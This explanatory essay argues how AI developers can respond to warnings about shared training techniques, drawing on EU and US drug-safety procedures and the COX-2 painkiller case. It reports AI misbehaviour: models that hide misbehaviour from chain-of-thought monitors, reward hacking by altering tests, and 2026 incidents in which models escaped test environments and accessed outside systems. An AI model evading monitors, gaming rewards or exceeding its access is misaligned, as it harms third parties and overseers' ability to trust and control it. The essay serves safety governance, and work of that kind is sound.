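# What an AI developer should do after a credible warning about a technique it shares with others

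## What a warning about a shared technique is

Companies that build large AI models use many of the same methods, so a danger that one company finds in a method may also be present in its rivals' models. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described such a danger in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that heavy training against signs of misbehaviour in that reasoning can produce a model that still misbehaves but no longer writes down its plan to do so. Other developers also train reasoning models, so any that read the paper had reason to ask whether their own training was having the same effect.

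A hazard warning is information from outside a company that a technique may cause harm, whether or not it already has. It can come as a research paper, a rival's disclosure, a private report or a government notice. The technique is shared if two or more developers use it. The receiving developer is the company that gets the warning and must decide what to do about it. Drug makers and airlines have faced that decision for decades and have procedures for it.

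### How developers build a model

A large AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights, and training adjusts them. The network's overall plan is its architecture. Most leading models use the same one, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

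Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model very large amounts of data, and the weights come to reflect the patterns in it. This stage often takes the most computing power. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a smaller, specially chosen set of data, such as examples of good answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the same assessment, compares fine-tuning to teaching a student through practice and feedback.

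In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. The method goes wrong when a model can score well without doing the work, for instance by altering the tests meant to check its code. Researchers call this reward hacking. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often a larger or older one, and it can transfer that model's traits along with its skills.

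A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer and that overseers can read. Baker and colleagues attribute its readability to how developers train these models. Pretraining on human text makes models likely to do useful reasoning in human language, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever reasoning leads to high-scoring answers. If the grader also scores the reasoning, training starts to favour reasoning that looks good.

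### Hazards, incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out definitions for the OECD. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as hazards. They also locate hazards in a system's design, training and operating context, so a shared training method can be a hazard for months without any visible effect.

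"Vulnerability" comes from computer security. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system of reporting AI flaws, defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the word "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability" for threats to software. A software company can often fix a vulnerability with a patch, but a model trained by a hazardous process keeps the effects in its weights, and changing the training code does nothing for the copies already in use.

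An episode from 2026 illustrates these terms. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out. The attack was an incident, and the weakness that let the models break out of their isolated test environment was a vulnerability. If the models had reached the internet but touched nobody's systems, OpenAI would have had a near miss. OpenAI's disclosure was a hazard warning for every other developer that ran similar tests.

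### What developers have in common

Shared techniques fall into four kinds: architectures, training methods, data or parent models, and testing practices together with the suppliers that run them.

The transformer is the obvious shared architecture, and changes to it can spread as it did. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning when it writes no steps down. The paper treats that ability as an imperfect sign that the model will be harder to monitor. Two months earlier, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) had relayed press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use a design called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the step-by-step sequence typical of reasoning models. A competitor that adopted the design could expect the same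 monitoring problem.

Two companies have accidentally graded chains of thought during training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI found the same kind of fault in its own past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, which came after OpenAI's own researchers had published the warning of March 2025.

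Faults pass through data and parent models, both from earlier models to later ones and between companies. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had the model imitate transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer can therefore abandon a practice and still inherit its results. Inheritance between companies is harder to see. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models on public benchmarks. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An outsider cannot tell from this figure what the models share, but each developer knows at least what went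 into its own model.

The fourth kind covers tests and the firms that run them. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment online. This fault differed from OpenAI's, whose models had broken out of an environment that was meant to be sealed. Anthropic could have missed it by looking only for the exact fault that OpenAI reported.

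### Why failures occur together

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where growing a single crop everywhere risks severe harm from one unexpected shock.

Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of a certain fault. If the faults arise independently, the chance that all five have it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the fault lies entirely in a technique that all five use, the chance is 10%, because either all of them have it or none do. When one developer finds an entirely shared fault, the others can therefore conclude that they have it too, whereas an independent fault would leave their chance at 10%. Real cases lie between these extremes, and much of the work of responding to a warning is finding out where.

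Research on models' mistakes suggests that the overlap is considerable, although the research covers wrong answers, not dangerous behaviour. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. Earlier work on other questions typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Because the questions differ and the models are no longer recent, the gap is only a rough guide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they shared a developer or base architecture, and also when they were more accurate, so the overlap may not shrink as models improve.

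Systems that share a component, however, do not always share its failures. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether separate systems fail the same individuals when they share training data or an underlying model. Sharing data often made failures more uniform. To the researchers' surprise, sharing an underlying model did not always do so, and the result depended on how each system adapted the model. Linear probing, which trains only a simple layer on top of the unchanged shared model, consistently gave more uniform failures than fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights. A developer that receives a warning about a common parent model may therefore have good grounds to think the warning does not apply to its own product, but it needs to know what its fine-tuning changed.

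The absence of a warning also doesn't show that a developer's system is free of a shared flaw. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call a flaw "transferable" when similar systems often have it too, and they observe that researchers who find one may report it to only one of the developers it affects. They add that recipients don't pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify every affected company separately.

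### What changes once the warning arrives

No developer can check for every conceivable fault, so before a warning, not knowing about a particular one may be a fair excuse. After the warning, the developer knows what to look for and roughly where. If it still does not look, it has made a decision that it may have to defend, particularly in court, where having been warned of a danger can affect liability.

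The same reasoning applies to a company's own earlier mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic less for the 8% error than for its response to a smaller error of the same type, which it had already noticed in the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that Anthropic should then have reworked its process so that the fault could not recur. It estimates, while admitting that this is speculative, that a few hours of one person's time would have exposed the larger error in the earlier models, and that a couple of weeks' work would have set up a fairly reliable check. Redwood also grants that Anthropic's safety case did not rely heavily on readable reasoning, so the problem was never a top priority there. Even so, once a developer knows that a fault is possible, it is hard to justify skipping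 a check that takes so little work.

This argument has limits. A large developer receives many reports, a good number of them mistaken, and fully investigating each one would leave no time for the serious ones. The right response depends on how credible the warning is and how bad the harm could be. Sometimes a short look and a written reason for stopping there are enough. Also, if knowing about a problem brings responsibility, a company may prefer not to hear about it.

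A developer may also fully understand a warning and go ahead anyway. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI's chief scientist, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety. It recommended that developers of the most advanced models consider how their decisions affect it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the design, but it had already been warned about the issue.

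### Three questions

A developer that receives a warning needs to answer separately whether the warning is true, whether it applies to the developer's own work, and what to do before it knows either, because a warning can be true and still be irrelevant to a particular company.

A warning is true if the technique causes the harm under the conditions reported, and those conditions are part of the claim. For example, OpenAI's 2025 finding concerned coding tasks, and the effect appeared only after a good deal of training against the chain of thought.

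A warning applies to a developer if the hazard can arise in that developer's own models, given how it built them. Company policy is a poor guide to this. Anthropic's general practice was not to train against chains of thought, so going by that practice, it would have concluded that a warning about doing so did not apply, but its reward code was reading them in 8% of episodes. Finding the technique in training also does not prove that it did damage. Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning.

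The remaining question arises because the other two take time to answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may adopt ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early but leave society exposed if they wait for proof. A developer is in a similar position, except that it can produce much of the missing evidence itself. For a rough calculation, let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *q* the probability that it applies to the developer if true, *L* the harm to expect during the investigation if the hazard is real and work continues as before, and *C* the cost of a temporary restriction that would prevent that harm. The restriction is justified when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.4, the probability that the developer has the problem is 0.2, so restricting makes sense if the harm would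 be more than five times the cost, even though there is an 80% chance that the developer has no problem.

Nobody will know these numbers precisely, and early evidence is usually limited. The law firm Lowenstein, advising clients after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures of July 2026, wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". A developer that receives a warning often has to choose its first measures with about that much evidence.

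The developer then responds in roughly this order. It assesses the warning, searches its own records for the same fault, and tries to reproduce the hazard under its own conditions. It restricts or pauses the technique if the risk warrants it, repairs what it finds, and reports to the people who need to know. If someone has been harmed, it may have to defend its conduct in court. If the warning is serious enough, the developer restricts or pauses the technique before it starts searching its records.

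## How drug safety turns a signal into a decision

Drug companies and their regulators also often have to act on limited evidence. Trials before approval are too small and too short to reveal every side effect, so companies and regulators keep looking for them after a medicine goes on sale. This work, called pharmacovigilance, follows a written procedure in the European Union, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, sets out in its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017).

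EMA defines a signal as information that suggests a new link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that seems likely enough to justify checking. A known side effect can lead to a new signal if it is more frequent or severe than doctors thought. A signal does not mean that the medicine caused the event. *Signal management*, a guide on EMA's website, notes that the patient's illness or another medicine may be responsible.

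### From signal to recommendation

The procedure has six steps. EMA's expert committee on drug safety, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), makes the later decisions. Either a rapporteur (an assessor the committee appoints) or a lead member state decides which signals reach the committee.

| Step | Who acts | On what evidence | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Companies, national regulators, EMA | Reports of suspected side effects, studies, scientific literature | Continuous, with a frequency that depends on the risk |
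| Validation | Whoever detected the signal | The case reports behind it, and whether the link is already known | No fixed limit |
| Confirmation | Rapporteur or lead member state | The validated signal and its documentation | 30 days after receiving it |
| Prioritisation | PRAC | Likely effect on patients and on the balance of benefit and risk | By the end of the meeting that discusses the signal |
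| Assessment | Rapporteur, with data from the companies | All available data, including trials and laboratory work | Normally two months for the companies, then two for the review |
| Recommendation | PRAC | The assessment report | At the next meeting, with publication within a month |

Most routine detection consists of searching databases of suspected side effects. The EU's database, EudraVigilance, holds reports about all companies' medicines. A company can request detailed case reports that other companies submitted if its safety duties require them and it promises confidentiality. From 2018, only companies with medicines on a pilot list had to search the database for signals. According to EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026), every company with a medicine authorised in the European Economic Area must now monitor the database. The same reform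 ended the special form that companies used to send validated signals to regulators. Companies now handle these signals through their own procedures and tell regulators through periodic safety reports or applications to change the product information.

In validation, a reviewer removes duplicate reports and decides whether the remaining evidence justifies more work. The evidence is stronger if the reaction began after the patient took the medicine, stopped when the patient stopped taking it and came back when the patient resumed. Stronger reactions at higher doses and a plausible biological mechanism also support the signal. A signal that fails this step is "non-validated", which means only that the evidence was insufficient at the time. New data can reopen even a "refuted" signal, which is one that failed the later, fuller assessment.

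At the confirmation stage, a second assessor, either the rapporteur or the lead member state, decides whether the signal deserves the committee's attention. The assessor may decline if another procedure already covers the problem, or if an earlier review examined it and little has changed since. It must justify a refusal in writing, and EMA shares that justification with the companies. If a signal concerns several rapporteurs or member states, only one of them needs to confirm it for it to go to the committee.

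When the committee sets priorities, it considers how severe and reversible the reaction is, how many people take the medicine, what would happen to patients who stopped, and whether they have other treatments. It then asks whether the signal is likely to apply to other substances in the same class. It can widen the inquiry to include those substances, and competitors then face formal questions about their own products.

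After the assessment, PRAC may decide that routine monitoring is enough, or ask for more data or a new study. It may recommend a change to the product information, a letter to doctors or a fuller review of the medicine's licence. The companies that supplied data can comment on the preliminary report, but they don't decide the outcome.

Confirmation, prioritisation and one round of assessment can take five months or more, which is too slow for some dangers. EMA therefore has a faster route for what it calls an emerging safety issue, a problem so serious that regulators may need to act promptly. Examples include an unexpected rise in deaths during a study and a decision by a regulator outside the EU to suspend a medicine. The company must notify the authorities within three working days of establishing that the problem meets the definition. EMA asks companies not to use this route for less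 urgent matters, because too many notifications would make the route useless.

Regulators and companies may also restrict a medicine before the assessment ends. EMA says they should consider appropriate measures at any stage if a risk may need prompt prevention. They must keep a dated record of their analyses, decisions and reasons, so that an inspector can later see why they pursued or dropped a signal.

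### The American 15-day rule

eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the US federal rule on medicines already on sale, requires companies to report each individual adverse event that is both serious and unexpected to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They must report it as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after first receiving the information.

"Serious" covers death, immediate danger to life, a stay in hospital, lasting disability, birth defects, and events that need treatment to prevent one of these. "Unexpected" means the drug's current label doesn't list the event. If the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, for example, liver tissue death is unexpected because it is more severe. The company must then investigate promptly and send any new information within another 15 days.

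The American deadline runs from when the company receives the information, whereas the European deadline for emerging safety issues runs from when the company establishes that it has such an issue. A company that is slow to reach a conclusion can delay the European deadline but not the American one. The American rule makes early reporting easier by stating that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm. However, when the event comes from a study of a drug already on sale, the 15-day duty applies only if the company concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event.

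### How to find a signal by counting reports

A large database receives more reports than people can read, so regulators use statistics to choose which ones to examine first. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple measure using the UK's database of suspected side effects. The proportional reporting ratio compares how large a share of one drug's reports name a particular reaction with the same share for other drugs:

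PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that name both the drug and the reaction, and *b* is the number that name the drug with some other reaction. For all other drugs, *c* is the number of reports that name the reaction and *d* the number that don't.

Suppose a database contains 500 reports about drug X and 50,000 about all other drugs. A certain reaction appears in 20 of the drug X reports (4%) and 200 of the others (0.4%), so the ratio of the two shares is 10. If drug X had the same share as the other drugs, two of its 500 reports would include the reaction.

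Evans and colleagues set three criteria for a signal: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared rises as chance becomes a poorer explanation for a difference. In the example it is about 140, and drug X easily meets all three criteria. If only two of 50 reports about drug X named the reaction, the ratio would still be 10, but two reports would be too few.

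Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 combinations of drug and reaction that met the criteria, a list short enough for experts to examine. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, and another 13% probably came from the disease under treatment. The remaining 17%, about 80 combinations, needed further evaluation.

A ratio of 10 does not mean that drug X makes the reaction ten times as likely, because the calculation uses only numbers of reports. Nobody knows how many patients took the drug without incident or had the reaction without reporting it. The ratio can also change even if the number of injured patients stays the same. If drug X had few other side effects, and its 20 reports of the reaction were among only 120 in total, the ratio would be about 42.

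A high ratio can have other causes. Patients who take a heart medicine are more likely than others to have heart attacks because they already have heart disease. News coverage of a suspected side effect can prompt doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) therefore treat such ratios as a first screening step and insist on a clinical review of the reports behind them. They note that some specialists call the habit of reading cause or risk into these figures "pharmacovigilance syndrome".

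A low ratio doesn't prove that a drug is safe either. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that the comparison assumes the other drugs are varied and most don't cause the reaction. Suppose instead that many of them belong to drug X's class and share its hazard, so that 2,000 of the 50,000 comparison reports list the reaction. The background share is then 4%, and drug X's ratio falls to 1 even though the drug is just as hazardous as before.

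Regulators must also choose how sensitive to make the search. If the threshold is low, they get more false alarms than they can investigate, and if it is high, they find real side effects late or miss them. EMA advises organisations to test a method on their own database because its performance varies between databases.

The method works best for reactions that are rare overall but often caused by a medicine when they do occur. It works less well when a drug raises the rate of something common, such as heart attacks, because a doctor has little reason to blame the drug for any single case. Researchers usually need a trial with a comparison group to find that kind of harm.

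### The COX-2 painkillers

Ibuprofen, naproxen and similar painkillers are non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, or NSAIDs. They block the enzyme cyclooxygenase, which has two main forms, and can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Around 2000, companies were selling newer drugs that mainly blocked the second form, COX-2, in the hope of relieving pain with less damage to the stomach. Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx. Pfizer sold celecoxib as Celebrex and later valdecoxib as Bextra.

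The first prominent warning came in late 2000 from VIGOR, a Merck trial that compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. According to the review *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, patients on rofecoxib had 2.37 times the risk of cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib raised the risk or naproxen lowered it. The trial's researchers favoured the second explanation, according to another review, *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*.

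Pfizer's drug, celecoxib, seemed free of the problem. The CLASS trial compared it with two older painkillers, ibuprofen and diclofenac, in about 8,000 people and found no difference in cardiovascular events. But *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events*, a later paper on another trial, notes that CLASS patients could take low-dose aspirin to protect their hearts, and that researchers later suspected ibuprofen of weakening this protection. If the older painkillers also carried a risk, a comparison with them could not show that celecoxib was safe.

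#### The trial that ended rofecoxib

A clearer answer came from the APPROVe trial, which Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) describe in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, but they also planned to monitor for heart problems. They randomly assigned 1,287 people to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to a placebo, for three years. The patients, their doctors and the outside committees that judged suspected cardiovascular events did not know who was taking rofecoxib.

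In the rofecoxib group, 46 people had a confirmed event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 in the placebo group. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.19 to 3.11, so the data were compatible with anything from a 19% increase in risk to roughly a tripling. Rofecoxib accounted for about seven extra events a year per 1,000 patients. Ten people died in each group.

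The trial stopped on September 30, 2004, about two months early, on the advice of its safety board and steering committee, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide. Bresalier and colleagues found that the two groups' event rates were similar for the first 18 months and then diverged. They made this comparison only after seeing the data, so it is weak evidence that the first 18 months are safe. In VIGOR, which used twice the dose, the rates began to separate after about two months. Still, a one-year trial at the lower dose might well have missed the harm.

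#### What the result meant for Pfizer

Pfizer now had to decide what a competitor's trial implied about its own drugs. If the harm came from blocking COX-2, which all these drugs do, it would be a class effect. That was plausible, because blocking COX-2 can raise blood pressure and reduce prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent clots. But something particular to rofecoxib could also have caused the harm.

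The early evidence about celecoxib (Celebrex) was reassuring. *Celebrex Cardiovascular Safety Supported In FDA/Kaiser Study* (Pink Sheet, November 2004) reported on a study of patient records by the FDA and the health care provider Kaiser Permanente. Patients on Celebrex tended to have fewer cardiovascular events than people who had stopped taking this kind of painkiller at least 60 days earlier. But these patients had chosen their treatments with their doctors, so the groups may have differed in ways the records didn't show.

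The next month, a randomised trial with a purpose similar to APPROVe's, the Adenoma Prevention with Celecoxib (APC) trial, produced a contrary result. *Cardiovascular risk associated with celecoxib in a clinical trial* (2005) reports that its 2,035 patients took a placebo or one of two doses of celecoxib. *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, by FDA officials Jenkins and Seligman (2005), gives the hazard ratios, which compare the rates of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke on the drug with those on placebo. The ratio was 2.5 at 200 mg twice a day and 3.4 at 400 mg twice a day. This rise with dose is stronger evidence that the drug caused the harm than a difference at one dose would be.

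Other trials of the same drug had different results. PreSAP, which was nearly identical to APC, gave patients 400 mg once a day and found a ratio of 1.1. ADAPT, a trial in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, used 200 mg twice a day and found no increase in events over placebo. In its preliminary results, the highest rate of events was among patients on naproxen, which VIGOR's researchers had thought might protect the heart.

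Small numbers of events may explain some of the disagreement. NEJM Clinician reports that APC had 7 events among 679 people on placebo and 16 among 685 on the lower dose, using a slightly broader count that includes heart failure. A few more or fewer events in either group would have changed the ratio considerably. PreSAP's once-daily dosing may also have mattered, but Jenkins and Seligman could not tell whether it did.

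Valdecoxib had no long-term trials. Two short trials in patients recovering from heart bypass surgery found about twice as many serious cardiovascular events on valdecoxib as on placebo, while a trial after other kinds of surgery found no difference. The drug also caused severe, sometimes fatal skin reactions more often than other COX-2 drugs did.

#### How companies and regulators responded

Pfizer kept selling celecoxib but agreed in December 2004 to suspend its advertising to consumers while the FDA examined the data, according to *FDA recommends limiting COX-2 inhibitors use*. This was a mild interim restriction, since doctors could still prescribe the drug as before.

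In Europe the inquiry had covered the whole class from the beginning. The European Commission asked for it in October 2004, soon after the withdrawal of rofecoxib (EMA, *European Medicines Agency announces regulatory action on COX-2 inhibitors*, 2005). In February 2005 EMA announced that the available data showed an increased cardiovascular risk for COX-2 drugs "as a class". It told doctors not to give any of them to patients who had heart disease caused by narrowed arteries or had had a stroke. Other patients could continue at the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time. EMA described these as interim measures until the review was complete.

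When the review ended in June, EMA's *European Medicines Agency concludes action on COX-2 inhibitors* announced a recommendation to suspend valdecoxib, which Pfizer had already withdrawn in April at the agency's request. Valdecoxib was singled out because it carried a danger of skin reactions in addition to the heart risk shared by the whole class. The other COX-2 drugs stayed on the market with new warnings and restrictions.

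In February 2005, the FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously that all three drugs sold in the United States increased cardiovascular risk, according to *COX inhibitors and breast cancer*, but they still supported selling them. A week later, *The New York Times* reported that ten of the voting members had recently consulted for the drugs' makers, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. These ties were a reason to treat the advisers' support with some caution, although the FDA also had the trial data.

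In April, Jenkins and Seligman recommended that the FDA ask Pfizer to withdraw valdecoxib, and the agency did so. The FDA's reasons included the lack of adequate data on the drug's cardiovascular safety. Celecoxib remained on sale with a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. Jenkins and Seligman also recommended a boxed warning for every other prescription NSAID, including the older ones.

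The two agencies thus defined the class differently. EMA said it was unclear whether the findings applied to the older painkillers, and began a separate review of them. Jenkins and Seligman thought the data fitted a class effect across all NSAIDs, pending better trials. They pointed out that most of the older drugs had never had a long trial against placebo, and that large trials hadn't clearly shown the newer ones to be worse. Some older drugs, such as diclofenac, also block COX-2 about as selectively as some of the newer ones, so selectivity didn't clearly separate the two groups.

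#### What PRECISION found

The PRECISION trial, which Nissen, Yeomans and colleagues published in 2016, compared celecoxib with the drugs patients would otherwise take. It assigned about 24,000 people with arthritis and raised cardiovascular risk to celecoxib, naproxen or ibuprofen. Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke occurred in 2.3% of those assigned to celecoxib, 2.5% for naproxen and 2.7% for ibuprofen. The researchers concluded that moderate doses of celecoxib were no worse for the heart than the other two drugs.

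PRECISION does not show that celecoxib is harmless. The trial had no placebo group, and the average dose was about 209 mg a day, roughly half the lower dose in APC. More than two-thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug, which tends to obscure differences between treatments. The result is compatible both with celecoxib being risky at high doses and with all three drugs carrying a similar risk.

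Merck's bad result for rofecoxib was therefore evidence about Pfizer's celecoxib. Within three months of rofecoxib's withdrawal, the APC trial found harm from celecoxib too, although the records study had just been reassuring. But the evidence did not show that celecoxib was as dangerous as rofecoxib, or more dangerous than older painkillers. If regulators had banned every COX-2 drug in 2005, many patients would have switched to naproxen or ibuprofen, which the PRECISION trial later found to be no safer for the heart.

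### What carries over to AI

An AI developer can adopt the graded steps with little change. It needs less evidence to open an inquiry than to restrict a technique, and less to restrict it for a month than to abandon it. It can close a weak warning and reopen it if more evidence arrives. It can also copy the separation between validation and confirmation by letting someone outside the team that uses the technique send a warning forward.

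AI developers can also adopt the practice of acting before proof. In February 2005, the EMA restricted a whole class of drugs four months before it finished its review, and set the strictest limits for the patients at greatest risk. A developer could similarly first restrict a suspect technique where a failure would do the most damage, such as in models that act without close supervision, while less risky work continues.

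A developer that compares its model only with rivals' models may miss a fault they all share, just as the reporting ratio fell to 1 when the comparison drugs had the same side effect. As in drug safety, the developer should also check whether the alternative is any safer before it replaces a technique.

Other parts of the drug safety system have no equivalent in AI. Developers have no common database where they routinely report suspected faults and can read the details of their competitors' cases. A developer sees only its own records and whatever others choose to publish, so it can't calculate anything like the proportional reporting ratio across the industry. It may never learn that three rivals have each seen the same odd behaviour once.

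AI techniques also lack a stable dose. A 25 mg tablet of rofecoxib contained the same amount of the same substance in every country, so doctors could apply the result of one trial to patients elsewhere. A rough equivalent in AI training is the share of episodes in which a grader reads the model's reasoning, which was about 8% for one Anthropic model. Another developer using the same percentage can't assume the same result, because the effect may also depend on what the grader rewards, how long training lasts and what the model learned earlier. Unlike a drug company, though, the developer can test several percentages on small models without endangering patients.

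The last difference is speed. APPROVe took more than four years from its first enrolment to its early end, and even the standard European assessment takes months. A developer may replace a model within that time, so an investigation tied to one model could finish after the model has left the market. The hazard can remain after the model is gone, because developers reuse training methods and train new models on the outputs of old ones. Investigators therefore have to track the technique and its effects from one model to the next.

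## How warnings arrive and how to judge them

Warnings reach AI developers by several routes, which differ mainly in how much detail they provide and so in how much of the claim the developer can check for itself.

Published research usually provides the most information for judging a warning. When OpenAI's researchers warned in March 2025 about training against a model's reasoning, they described the tasks and the training set-up, so another developer could compare both with its own. But nobody sends a paper to every company it concerns, so a developer needs staff who read the literature for warnings, whether or not the law requires it.

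A rival's disclosure is especially relevant because it describes something that happened at a similar company. It may be incomplete at first, because the rival is still investigating and chooses what to publish. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but it didn't publish its report acknowledging that it could have reacted sooner until late August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Competitors that ran similar tests had to choose their first measures weeks before that report came out.

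Government notices can be based on secret information that a company would otherwise never receive, but they can also be too vague to check, as the cryptography warnings of December 2026 were.

### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

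- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or the ability to act autonomously

The Forum had already tried briefing researchers at other companies on its members' publications, including Anthropic's work on jailbreaks. Such briefings help because a published warning may otherwise never reach the right person.

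In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum said this sharing had helped members make their models safer, but it gave no figures and described no specific fix. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often a warning led a company to change anything.

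It is also unclear whether this exchange covers dangerous training methods. Its first category is weaknesses that may compromise a model's "safety, security, or intended functionality", and a training method that teaches a model to hide its plans would do that. But the category's examples are all attacks or ways around a model's safeguards. A developer whose own reward code accidentally reads the chain of thought has not suffered an attack, so its staff might reasonably conclude the agreement doesn't apply.

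According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients of shared information may use it to inform safety-related model development and to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. A member that received a warning about a training method could therefore check its own training for the fault and correct it. The document also recommends voluntary sharing of near misses and other early signs of trouble that are not serious enough for a formal report to government. Accidental training faults often fit that description.

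A member can probably send such a warning through the Forum, but it is not required to. The Forum could remove the doubt by adding training faults to its examples. It could also do more for companies outside its six members, and it plans to try sharing with other leading developers.

### Flaw reports from outsiders

Independent researchers and users normally see a model's outputs but not its training, so they report problems in the outputs. The developer then has to work out whether a shared technique caused them.

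A researcher who suspects that a common training method is hazardous has no obvious form to fill in. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre et al.) surveyed 12 reporting systems, including four run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Those four accept only reports of vulnerabilities or safety incidents involving the company's own products.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three remedies, one of which is a standard flaw report. Longpre and Appel explain that the report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy the flaw violates. If the flaw appears in a model's answers, the report should also include how often the bad answers occur, since a model may respond differently to the same prompt.

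Another remedy is legal protection. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, which researchers may need to do to find a flaw. The proposal asks companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules.

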